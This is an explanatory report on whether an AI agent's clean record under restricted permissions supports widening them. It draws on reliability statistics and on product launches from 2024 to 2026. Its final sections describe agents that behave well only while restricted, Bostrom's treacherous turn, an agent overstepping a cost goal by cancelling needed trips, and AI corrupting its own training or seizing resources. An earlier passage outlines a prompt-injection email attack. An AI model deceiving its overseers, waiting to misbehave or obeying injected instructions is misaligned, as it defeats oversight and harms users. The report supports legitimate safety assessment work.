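# Whether an AI agent's record under tight permissions supports giving it wider ones

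## How agents' permissions have widened, and the question this raises

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions as well as producing text. It combines an AI model, usually a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, with tools, which are pieces of software that let the model open a web page, run code, send an email or pay for something. Since 2024, the companies that build agents have widened their permissions in steps, often starting with a small group of users under tight limits and then loosening them. A common argument for the next step is that the last one went well. The strength of this argument depends on what the agent could have done wrong while the limits were in place.

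The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even the leading developers define it with different emphases. OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own steps and choice of tools. Both definitions cover the systems discussed in this report.

### Autonomy, capability and permission

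Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy differs from capability, which is what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. To show this, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that is asked, at each of five levels of autonomy, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent's model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

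1. Operator: the user plans and does the work. The agent helps when asked, for instance by summarising a report that the user has open.
2. Collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and direction. The user can comment or pause it but cannot take the controls.
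4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it cannot go on alone, as when it meets a login page or reaches an action that needs a signature.
5. Observer: the agent delivers the finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

This scale measures how much a person is involved, not how much damage the agent could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous even though it can affect very little.

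An agent's permission is what its user, or the business that deploys it, allows it to do: which sites, tools and accounts it may use, how much it may spend, how long it may run, and whether it may act without asking. In Presence, a product that OpenAI sells to businesses, each agent receives only the access its job requires, and the business decides when the agent needs approval and when a person should take over. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares this to employment, where an employee may be able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval first. In the paper's account, an agent's capability determines the most permission it can sensibly have, and the organisation chooses a level at or below that according to the risk.

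Much of this permission takes effect through approval prompts, in which the user allows or refuses one action before the agent takes it. Users can often switch the prompts off, sometimes without realising it. Mint reports that Meta's agent Muse, acting for the technology reviewer Matt Robb, accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard in September 2026 and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had expected Muse to ask him first, but he later found that he had set the permission to "Always".

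### The steps from 2024 to 2026

The main steps at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta ran as follows.

- 2024: Anthropic described its work on a model that uses a computer, one of the early examples that Feng and colleagues cite.
- 17 July 2025: OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined a browser, a terminal for running code and connections to accounts such as Gmail. It asked before making a purchase and refused to make bank transfers. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company accepted that the added tools and the larger number of users made the overall risk higher than before, even with new safeguards.
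- 26 August 2025: Anthropic began a trial of Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets its model Claude read, click and navigate websites. By 24 November users could schedule recurring tasks, or approve a plan once and let Claude carry out all of it, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*.
- 29 September 2025: OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT, starting with sellers on Etsy, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the same year Google introduced a protocol for payments by agents, according to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex*.
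- April 2026: OpenAI's workspace agents could carry on long tasks in the cloud while their users were offline, Ubergizmo (2026) reported.
- 15 May 2026: OpenAI let some American subscribers connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT and ask questions about them. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) gives learning from real use as a reason for starting small. The wider release came on 25 June.
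- August 2026: Claude in Chrome left its trial. Users no longer had to approve every action, because a classifier (an automatic check) now compared each action with the user's request and blocked those that did not match, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains.
- 8 September 2026: Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that keeps working after its user closes the app. It can send email and buy things, and by Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) it checks with the user before doing either.
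- 29 September 2026: OpenAI announced "dots", always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Anthropic followed in October with Claude Duet. By then Google was offering a round-the-clock agent too, Gemini Spark.
- 13 November 2026: OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, through which dots can pay by card. The user approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI eventually wants agents to make some purchases without individual approval, within limits on amount, product category and time, though only after it has added safeguards, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Can Now Shop And Pay For You*.

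Claude in Chrome is the clearest example of widening permissions. In about a year its users went from approving single actions to approving whole plans, and then to leaving routine approval to software. Permissions for payments have widened more slowly. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all still said that users approve purchases, and Claude Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if its user agrees, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. OpenAI soon turned away from its first checkout feature (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026). Meta delayed its agent Muse in April 2026 to make it more secure, and a Meta vice president told Reuters that the extra work had brought it over the company's minimum bar (Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other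 apps*, 2026).

An agent often changes as its permissions widen, which makes it harder to compare one step with the next. In the autumn of 2025, the default model in Claude in Chrome changed twice in under three weeks, so a record from the product's first months covers several models.

### Two readings of a clean record

Suppose an agent has worked for a year without a payment card, and so has never misused one. A trusting reader of this record would conclude that the agent is careful and that its owner can reasonably give it a card. A sceptic would answer that the agent had no chance to misuse a card, so its record is no evidence of what it would do with one.

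Two terms help to separate these. An opportunity is a situation in which a harmful action was open to the agent and would have served its task or goal. Propensity is how often the agent takes a harmful action when it has the opportunity. If all opportunities were alike, the two would combine simply:

expected harmful actions = opportunities × propensity

With no opportunities the product is zero whatever the propensity. Take two invented agents, one that would misuse a card on 1 occasion in 100 and one that never would. After a year without cards their records are identical. Give each of them 1,000 purchases in which misuse is possible and useful, and the first will misuse the card about ten times. (Real opportunities are not alike, and an agent may behave well in front of one kind of temptation and badly in front of another. So a single figure for propensity is already a simplification.)

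Current products let an agent pay with a card without seeing its number. Muse can use a stored payment method without seeing it, and ChatGPT Wallet has the payment network issue a substitute for the card number. Such an agent cannot leak the number, so a year without leaks is no evidence that it would keep the number private if it had it. The agent can still choose the wrong item or seller, and its record does provide evidence about those mistakes, provided that someone has logged the purchases it proposed and the user refused, as well as those that went through.

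Harm can also start outside the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file to make an agent act against its user. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to the attacker. An agent that has worked for a year on a few trusted sites may never have faced such an attack. Its record, however good, is then weak evidence of how it would cope on the open web.

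Developers lean towards the trusting reading when they cite past use as a reason for trust now. OpenAI does this when it tells businesses that years of work with customers have proven Presence. Anthropic instead justifies releasing Claude in Chrome by citing new defences and tests with deliberate attacks. On the sceptical side, Feng and colleagues hold that a new tool or environment can change how an agent behaves, so either change would void the certificate of permitted autonomy that they propose. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) repeats his expectation that nobody can build browser agents safely. His objection is based on prompt injection, and he makes no general claim about clean records.

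### Four kinds of change

The better reading depends partly on whether the wider permission allows more kinds of action, raises the stakes, lengthens runs or reduces review.

An agent's record is hardest to apply when new permissions allow a new kind of action, because the record contains no instance of that action. An agent that has only read a bank balance, for example, has never chosen whether to make a payment. Anyone who uses its record to justify letting it make payments is assuming that reading and paying are similar, and has to argue for that separately.

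The stakes can rise while the action stays the same. An agent that has ordered groceries for $50 may now order a laptop for $2,000 through the same checkout page. Its error rate may well carry over, but a rate that was tolerable for groceries may not be for laptops. The rate could also rise, since larger sums give attackers more reason to try. Spending caps would let the stakes increase gradually, and Visa and OpenAI announced plans for them in June 2026, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Whether anyone can undo the action matters as much as the amount. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that changes a stored program, where a person can reverse the changes, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant.

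Agents on longer runs take more steps between human checks. Suppose each step goes wrong 1 time in 1,000, independently of the others. A task of 10 steps then contains an error about 1% of the time, and a task of 500 steps about 39% of the time. Here the record from short tasks does carry over to long ones, and it supports more caution. This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound when no user steps in, and a record of short tasks would contain little evidence of that.

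With less review, the agent takes the same actions at the same stakes, but nobody checks each one. A record from the earlier period describes the agent and its reviewer together. If a user refused five bad purchases in a year, the list of completed purchases looks clean, but without the user it would have included those five. Logs of refused proposals would largely fix this, and with them an old record could be a better guide to how the agent will do with less review than to how it will do with a new kind of action. Zheng and colleagues expect that once step-by-step supervision ends, failures will come more often from badly specified goals and limits than from mistakes in carrying out the work. A supervised record gives less evidence about such goals and limits, because a supervisor can correct a poor instruction along the way.

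Releases often combine several of these changes. ChatGPT Wallet added a new kind of action and raised the stakes, but a person still checked every purchase. The August 2026 release of Claude in Chrome mainly reduced review. Muse launched with email, purchases and unattended running, so even a perfect record from a simpler assistant would have left most of its new permissions untested.

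## What a failure-free record can show statistically

### The rule of three

If a system completes n independent trials without failing, and its chance of failure is the same in each, then with 95% confidence that chance is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the failure probability at which a system would have only a 5% chance of completing all n trials without failing. A system that fails with probability p in each trial completes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

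According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a run without failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean the system has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what was reasonable to believe about the system before the run.

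Driverless cars show how demanding the rule is. American drivers in 2016 had about one fatal accident for every 85 million miles. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, calculate that a driverless car would need to drive 255 million miles without a death, three times 85 million, to show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate. After one death the requirement rises to 403 million miles, and after two to 535 million.

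Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, described requirements so strict that a system could fall well short of them and still pass any feasible test. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give the example of civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free flight hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying without a break. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that if engineers want assurance for far more operation than they have observed, most of their confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how carefully they built the software.

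Trials are much easier to collect for AI agents than for aircraft. A popular agent could get through hundreds of millions of sessions without anyone setting up a test, so the number of trials is less often the obstacle and their quality matters more.

One weakness is that the trials may not be independent. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that every car in a fleet has the same software defects, and that a blizzard, the end of daylight saving time or a coordinated attack can affect many cars at once. Agents that run on the same model have this problem too. Suppose 10,000 sessions came from 100 users who each repeated one task 100 times, and the agent always handled the same task the same way. The record then contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.03%.

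The system may also have changed during the period the record covers. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that experience from before the last change that could affect safety generally shouldn't count, because a fix can introduce a new fault. On this view, Claude in Chrome's record restarted each time its default model changed.

### Counting opportunities instead of sessions

Suppose the trials are independent and the agent does not change. If it has completed 10,000 sessions without a harmful action, the rule of three puts its rate of harmful actions below 0.03% per session, with 95% confidence. But if only 1 session in 1,000 offered a harmful option that would have served the agent's task, it had only 10 opportunities. The 95% upper bound on its probability of taking such an opportunity is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. An agent with a 25% probability of taking each opportunity would still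 have had a better than 5% chance of this clean record. If no session offered such an option, the record places no bound on that probability.

Both bounds are correct. The 0.03% applies to future sessions that resemble the old ones, so it is the right figure for deciding whether to continue under the same permissions. The 26% matters more for wider permissions. If the new permissions put a harmful option into 1 session in 10, the record is compatible with harmful actions in up to 2.6% of sessions, or about 260 of the next 10,000, compared with at most 3 if nothing had changed.

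Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, and so how far the evidence should shift someone undecided between them. If a careful agent misuses 0.1% of its opportunities and a careless one misuses 10%, the ratio in favour of the careful agent after m opportunities without misuse is (0.999/0.9)^m.

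| Clean opportunities | 95% upper bound on propensity | Likelihood ratio, careful against careless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.8 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 23 |
| 100 | 3% | 34,000 |

Someone who initially thought the careful agent and the worse one equally likely would be 74% sure of having the careful one after 10 opportunities without misuse, and 96% sure after 30. Any number of sessions without an opportunity would leave these figures unchanged. Smaller differences in misuse rates take more opportunities to detect. If the worse agent misuses 1% of its opportunities instead of 10%, 100 clean opportunities give a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 in favor of the careful agent.

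All of this assumes that somebody knows how many opportunities there were. In practice a developer would have to go through the logs and judge which sessions offered a harmful option, and a small difference in that judgement has a large effect. If the count in the example could be anything from 1 to 100, the bound could be anything from 95% to 3%. (The calculation also assumes that the agent's propensity is fixed, which would be false of an agent that chooses when to misbehave.)

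The people who work with a system may give it fewer chances to fail. Koopman, Kane and Black call this the human filter pitfall. They imagine an emergency braking system that copes badly with obstacles on tight curves. If drivers habitually slow down on such curves, the system's record will show little sign of the weakness until a driverless car takes the curves faster and exposes it. People who use agents probably filter in a similar way. Someone who suspects that an agent handles angry customers badly will answer those customers themselves, so the agent's record will consist mostly of easy cases.

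A clean record may also leave out failures that did happen. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, a 2019 post on the weaknesses of arguments from past use, observes that people tend not to report failures with minor consequences, since reporting takes effort and brings little reward. Backup systems make this worse by keeping the consequences of most failures small. An agent's approval prompt is such a backup. When a user refuses a bad purchase, no harm is done, and the user has little reason to report the agent's mistake.

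### Actions the old permissions never allowed

The case of zero opportunities is an instance of a more general condition. Off-policy evaluation is a set of methods for estimating how one way of choosing actions would perform from records of another. Researchers call the way of choosing that produced the records the logging policy, and the one they want to assess the target policy. A common method is to reweight the records. If the target policy would take an action five times as often as the logging policy did in the same situation, each logged instance of that action counts five times. In symbols, an instance of action a in situation x has the weight

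π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

where π₀ is the logging policy and π the target policy. The method works only if the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. This condition is called overlap, or positivity. Where it fails, the weight would require division by zero, and the records contain no instances to reweight.

Suppose that, under its old settings, an email agent sent replies directly in 1% of 10,000 tasks and saved drafts for the user in the rest. Its owner wants to know how it would do if it sent replies directly in half of all tasks. Over another 10,000 tasks, that would mean 5,000 sent replies, so each of the 100 in the record has to represent 50, which makes the estimate rough. If the old settings had forbidden sending, the record would contain no sent replies to base an estimate on, however many drafts it included.

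The owner could still apply the record to new actions by assuming, for example, that the agent would send exactly what it now drafts. This is fairly plausible for email, and a reviewer could read the drafts to see how many would have caused trouble. It is much less plausible that an agent would handle payments as well as it has read bank balances. In either case, a longer record of the old actions does not make the assumption more plausible.

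A record also doesn't show what would have happened if a blocked action had been approved, or an approved one blocked. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's plan or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To find out, an analyst has to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer partly depends on a model of how other drivers would have reacted. A log of an agent's refused proposals should likewise include enough context for someone to judge later whether each one was harmful.

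Salako and Muhammad also find that logs without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their illustrative log, the monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions. Two were needless interventions and two were missed dangers. If only 20 of the 50,000 situations were dangerous, the monitor missed a tenth of the dangers, but a log that recorded only "four errors in 50,000" would not show this.

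### Conservative Bayesian inference

The methods so far use only the record, but developers usually also know other things, such as how the agent did in tests before release. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the record. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then reweights each rate in proportion to how likely the observed record would be at that rate. If the failure rate is x, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − x)^n, so a clean record shifts belief towards low rates.

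Choosing the prior is the difficult part. The choice would hardly matter if the data contained many failures, but with none, the answer depends heavily on it. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors often pick a distribution because it is mathematically convenient, and so bring in beliefs they have no evidence for.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor commits only to a partial belief that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them leads to, so anyone who accepts the partial belief can be at least that confident.

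Suppose that the assessor holds this belief and wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate the belief allows, and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each clean trial multiplies them by 0.99999/0.999, so about 755 trials are enough. The rule of three would require about 3,000 for the same bound, though the two kinds of confidence do not mean the same thing. Bishop and colleagues report a similar reduction for cars, where 90% prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than the target would reduce the death-free driving needed from 275 million miles to 69 million.

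The gain in confidence depends on how often the agent had a chance to fail. If the failure is misusing an opportunity, and the agent had 10 opportunities in 10,000 sessions, the assessor's confidence rises from 90% to only 90.1%. With no opportunities it stays at 90%, so all of the assurance comes from the assessor's prior belief.

### How clean operation can justify more operation

Developers who start with a small pilot and expand it after each stage without failures are relying on what Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. Some initial confidence justifies a short period of operation, and operating without failure adds enough confidence to justify more. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much more operation is justified.

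They do not try to estimate a failure rate. They ask how likely the system is to get through a definite amount of future operation without a mishap, and make these assumptions:

- The system handles a series of demands, meaning occasions on which it has to act, such as trips or miles. Mishaps on different demands are independent and equally probable.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes, so future demands come from the same distribution as past ones.
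- No mishap has occurred so far.
- Before operation begins, the assessor has some justified confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault at all, so that its failure rate is exactly zero. The assessor need not say anything about how bad the system would be otherwise.

The result depends only on that prior confidence and on the ratio of future to past operation. The table below gives the prior confidence needed for different levels of assurance that the future period will also have no mishaps.

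| Future operation as a multiple of past | Prior needed for 90% assurance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The 92% entry, which gives 95% assurance over five times the past operation, starts from an 8% chance that the system has a fault. The worst case is a fault with about a 69% chance of staying hidden through the past period, because a more frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a rarer one would be less likely to appear soon. After the clean period, the chance that the system has such a fault falls from 8% to 5.7%. Such a fault would have an 84% chance of causing a mishap in the next period, which is five times as long. Multiplying 5.7% by 84% gives a risk of about 4.8%.

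The bottom row illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's argument. To predict that the system will run without a mishap for a hundred times as long as it already has, an assessor must have been almost as confident as the conclusion requires before seeing the clean record, which adds next to nothing. The record adds much more to a prediction over a shorter period. Someone who initially gave the system only an even chance of being free of faults can still be 95% sure that it will run without a mishap for a fifth as long as it already has.

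Bishop and colleagues also work out how fleet growth shortens the period this assurance covers. If a clean record supports five times as much further operation, two clean months with a constant number of vehicles support ten more. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, a clean year supports only about another year and a half. In one of their examples, 5 vehicles run for 24 months before the factory starts adding 10 a month, and the assured period drops to 10 months. If the factory adds only 3 a month for the first year, the assured period drops no lower than 15.4 months.

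Software can gain users much faster than a fleet of vehicles can grow. If 1,000 people use an agent for 90 days in a pilot without a mishap, the same multiple of five means that those 90,000 user-days provide assurance for 450,000 more. If the developer then opens the agent to a million daily users, they will exceed that number in less than half a day.

The assumptions are also hard to meet for AI agents. Bishop and colleagues think a failure rate of zero is plausible for simple, thoroughly checked systems in controlled surroundings, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. They do not expect it of self-driving cars on public roads, because these cars rely heavily on machine learning, and the same problem applies to agents built on language models. For such cars, they offer an approximation that holds for a short early period, when a very low failure rate has nearly the same effect as zero.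 In their example, a developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% assurance. The developer may then run one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If the fleet then stops growing, its 13 accident-free vehicle-months support running the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it proves that the failure rate is not zero. The calculation also does not apply if future demands differ from past ones. Bishop and colleagues give the example of using a summer's driving to predict how a car will do in winter. Widening an agent's permissions is often such a change, since it is meant to let the agent do things it could not do before.

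### Carrying a record into new conditions

The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past experience as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that this is too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. They think the old evidence should still count, but somewhat less. To decide how much, they use the no-worse-than assumption, the belief that failure is no more likely in the new conditions than in the old.

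Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a driverless car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same. The assessor has these beliefs:

- With 80% confidence in each season, the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. (A scenario is a short stretch of driving, with its traffic and weather.)
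- With 90% confidence, the car is no likelier to fail in summer than in winter. The support for this is that difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

The claim to be established is that the car fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000. As before, the method looks for the worst prior that fits these beliefs, except that the prior now covers the two failure rates jointly. By the authors' calculation, 200 clean summer scenarios alone give 84.4% confidence in the claim, and adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. They report that the 1,000 winter scenarios do the work of about 120 summer ones. (These figures are the authors' own, and the paper omits the proof of its theorem.)

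So it takes roughly eight old trials to replace one new trial, even though the car is unchanged and the new conditions are probably easier. The benefit also levels off as winter evidence accumulates, because more winter driving can make the assessor surer about winter but cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse.

Beyond some point, more old evidence can even increase the amount of new evidence needed. Salako and colleagues found this in a closely related model of a car moving from one city to another. At first, more clean miles in the old city reduced the number needed in the new one. Past roughly 500 million clean trials, the requirement began to rise, and it rose without limit. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a car that is superb in the first city and poor in the second. Such a car would produce an extremely long clean record in the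 first city, so the record makes this possibility more probable relative to the others. Similarly, a spotless record under restrictions is consistent with an agent that is safe only because of those restrictions.

The no-worse-than assumption therefore needs its own support, and Salako and colleagues describe several ways to provide it. One is to add an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor never causes an accident, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too, so its failure rate cannot be higher. Another is to test the system under harder conditions than it will meet in use. Let qᵢ be the chance of failure in situations of type i, and let tᵢ be how often they occur. The overall failure rate is the sum of tᵢqᵢ over all the types. If the types with high qᵢ are more common in the test than in use, the failure rate will be lower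 in use.

A wider permission normally reverses both arguments. Removing approval prompts takes away a monitor, and allowing a new kind of action adds a term to the sum whose qᵢ nobody has observed. Suppose an agent fails in 0.01% of its old tasks, and payments, which it has never made, will be 1% of its new ones. If it fails in 5% of payments, its overall failure rate rises to about 0.06%, six times what it was. The no-worse-than assumption would hold only if the agent were at least as reliable with payments as with its existing tasks.

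There are exceptions. A developer may improve an agent's defences while widening its permissions, and then has to show that the improvement outweighs the added risk. Anthropic argued this way for releasing Claude in Chrome, citing new defences and tests with deliberate attacks. A developer can also make the test conditions harder than those after release, by giving the agent many harmful options in testing and then releasing it where they are rare. A clean record from such a test would carry over much better than one from a pilot where the agent had few chances to do harm.

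### Koopman's objection to relying on exposure

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a developer cannot establish safety by accumulating clean miles in stages. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he said that this approach exposes other road users to undue risk. His slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), list three versions of it: adding up miles, deploying in phases, and arguing that the system is "probably perfect". The third resembles the prior confidence in a zero failure rate that Bishop and colleagues start from. Koopman concludes that none of the three will work as their users hope, and that testing cars on public roads without a driver remains unsafe.

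A calculation supports the worry about phases. A hypothetical car causes a death every million miles on average, which makes it about 85 times as dangerous as the average American driver in 2016. Its developer plans phases of 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 miles, and moves on after each one without a death. The car has a 90% chance of passing the first phase and about a 50% chance of passing all three and going on to a larger fourth phase. The danger comes from treating each phase without a death as sufficient reason for the next, when the developer could have used the rule of three to see that 700,000 miles without a death show only that the car causes less than about one death every 230,000 miles.

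Rare events make the problem worse. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data, uses it to simulate 10 billion miles, and drives 10 million test miles without incident. Many kinds of event that happen about once in 100 million miles will be missing from the data, and therefore from the simulations. There may be so many of these kinds that the cars meet one of them quite often. Koopman and Wagner also warn that a developer can reach an impressive total by driving mostly "easy" miles. The equivalent for an agent would be many sessions with few opportunities for harm.

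Koopman's alternative is to bootstrap on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The support for that argument has to grow from one stage to the next, and clean miles are only one part of that support. Koopman and Wagner give a fuller account, although they do not use the word "bootstrapping". Before release, the developer should test as much as is practicable and follow sound engineering practice, until the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety. Even a small pilot has to meet this standard for its own scale. The expectation will still have wide error bars, which the developer commits to narrowing with evidence from use.

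That evidence comes from safety performance indicators, measurements that the developer ties to particular claims in the safety case. Near misses are especially useful because they are usually much more common than accidents. By finding and correcting their causes, the developer can gain confidence faster than losses accumulate. Koopman and Wagner insist that the developer still can't justify a low initial standard by saying that later updates will fix the faults.

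The safety case for a shopping agent might include the claim that the agent buys only from sellers its user would accept. While users must approve each purchase, the developer can measure how often they refuse one because of the seller, and how often a dubious seller offered the best price, giving the agent an opportunity to choose badly. If dubious sellers often had the best price and the agent hardly ever proposed buying from them, the developer has some evidence for letting it buy without approval. If dubious sellers almost never had the best price, the claim remains untested, however many purchases went through.

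A safety case can omit a danger that nobody thought of, and the developer who writes it usually wants to release the product. Koopman and Wagner rely on a strong safety culture to deal with this, which is hard for outsiders to verify. Koopman's opponents, Bishop and colleagues, also need confidence from a source other than operation before they can begin their calculation, and they say their method creates no evidence "out of thin air". The two sides disagree mainly about how much further a failure-free period should allow a developer to go, and Bishop and colleagues defend a numerical answer only where the system and its conditions stay the same.

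## Whether an agent might behave well only while it is restricted

The calculations so far assume that an agent which misuses 1% of its opportunities in a pilot will misuse the same share after a wide release. Several writers on AI risk doubt this. Their main worry is strategic waiting, in which an agent behaves well while restricted because it could gain more by misbehaving later.

Suppose an assessor thinks it 90% likely that an agent is careful and never misuses an opportunity, 9% likely that it is careless and misuses one in ten, and 1% likely that it is waiting for wider permissions before it misbehaves. After 100 opportunities without misuse, the probability that the agent is careless falls to about 3 in a million, while the probability that it is waiting rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%. A waiting agent and a careful one produce the same record under restriction, so the assessor needs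 evidence other than a longer record to tell them apart.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage that appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a future in which AI-controlled cars and military robots cause occasional accidents. The accidents become rarer as the systems become smarter, and people conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then develop a much more general AI and test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. They grow more confident in its behaviour as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, pursues its own goals without warning.

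The safety record in this story is accurate. Greater intelligence did reduce blunders, but it would also help an AI recognise when defiance would fail, and both effects look like good behaviour.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its developers to replace it with a system with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigated would think they had learned something and trust the next system more.

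In another of his versions, the AI has no earlier plan to deceive. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can only do this by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes capable enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A wider permission could have a similar effect on a more ordinary agent. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce travel costs. While the agent can only search for flights, it finds cheaper ones. Once it can also change bookings, it may start cancelling trips that people need, even though its goal has not changed and it was not hiding anything before.

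These scenarios show that an agent with a good and improving record could still turn treacherous later, but they do not show how likely a treacherous turn is.

### Mistakes that retraining can correct

The damage that a waiting agent could do depends on whether anyone can correct it in time. *Low-stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a situation as low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that only average behaviour over a long period is important. That period has to be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

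In a low-stakes situation, the developer does not need to foresee every new condition. When conditions change, the agent may do badly for a while, but retraining on its recent decisions will correct it, and the mistakes made in the meantime will have cost little. Christiano expresses this with three quantities. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single decision can make, k the number of decisions the agent makes before the developer can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the agent's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned agent, to grow no faster than

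ρ × k × √T

If a shopping agent's worst decision costs $50 and it makes 100 decisions before each correction, its shortfall over a million decisions would be at most about $5 million, or $5 per decision, ignoring a constant factor. Over 100 million decisions, it would be at most about 50 cents per decision. Mathematicians can prove this kind of bound for a simple class of learning problems, but usually not for neural networks. Christiano still thinks it reasonable to expect something similar for them.

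Wider permissions can increase both ρ and k. Larger purchases increase ρ, and longer runs and less review increase k because the agent makes more decisions before anyone examines the results. When both are small, an agent gains little by waiting to misbehave, because retraining would change it soon after it started.

The bound does not help if one decision could do irreversible harm, for example by letting an AI corrupt its own training or seize resources. Christiano treats such catastrophes as a separate problem, which other researchers call high-stakes alignment. He also warns that low stakes are not enough if people cannot understand what an AI is doing. The situation could then worsen through thousands of small changes, and retraining would not help because nobody would know which decisions to correct.

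### Before and after misbehaviour could succeed

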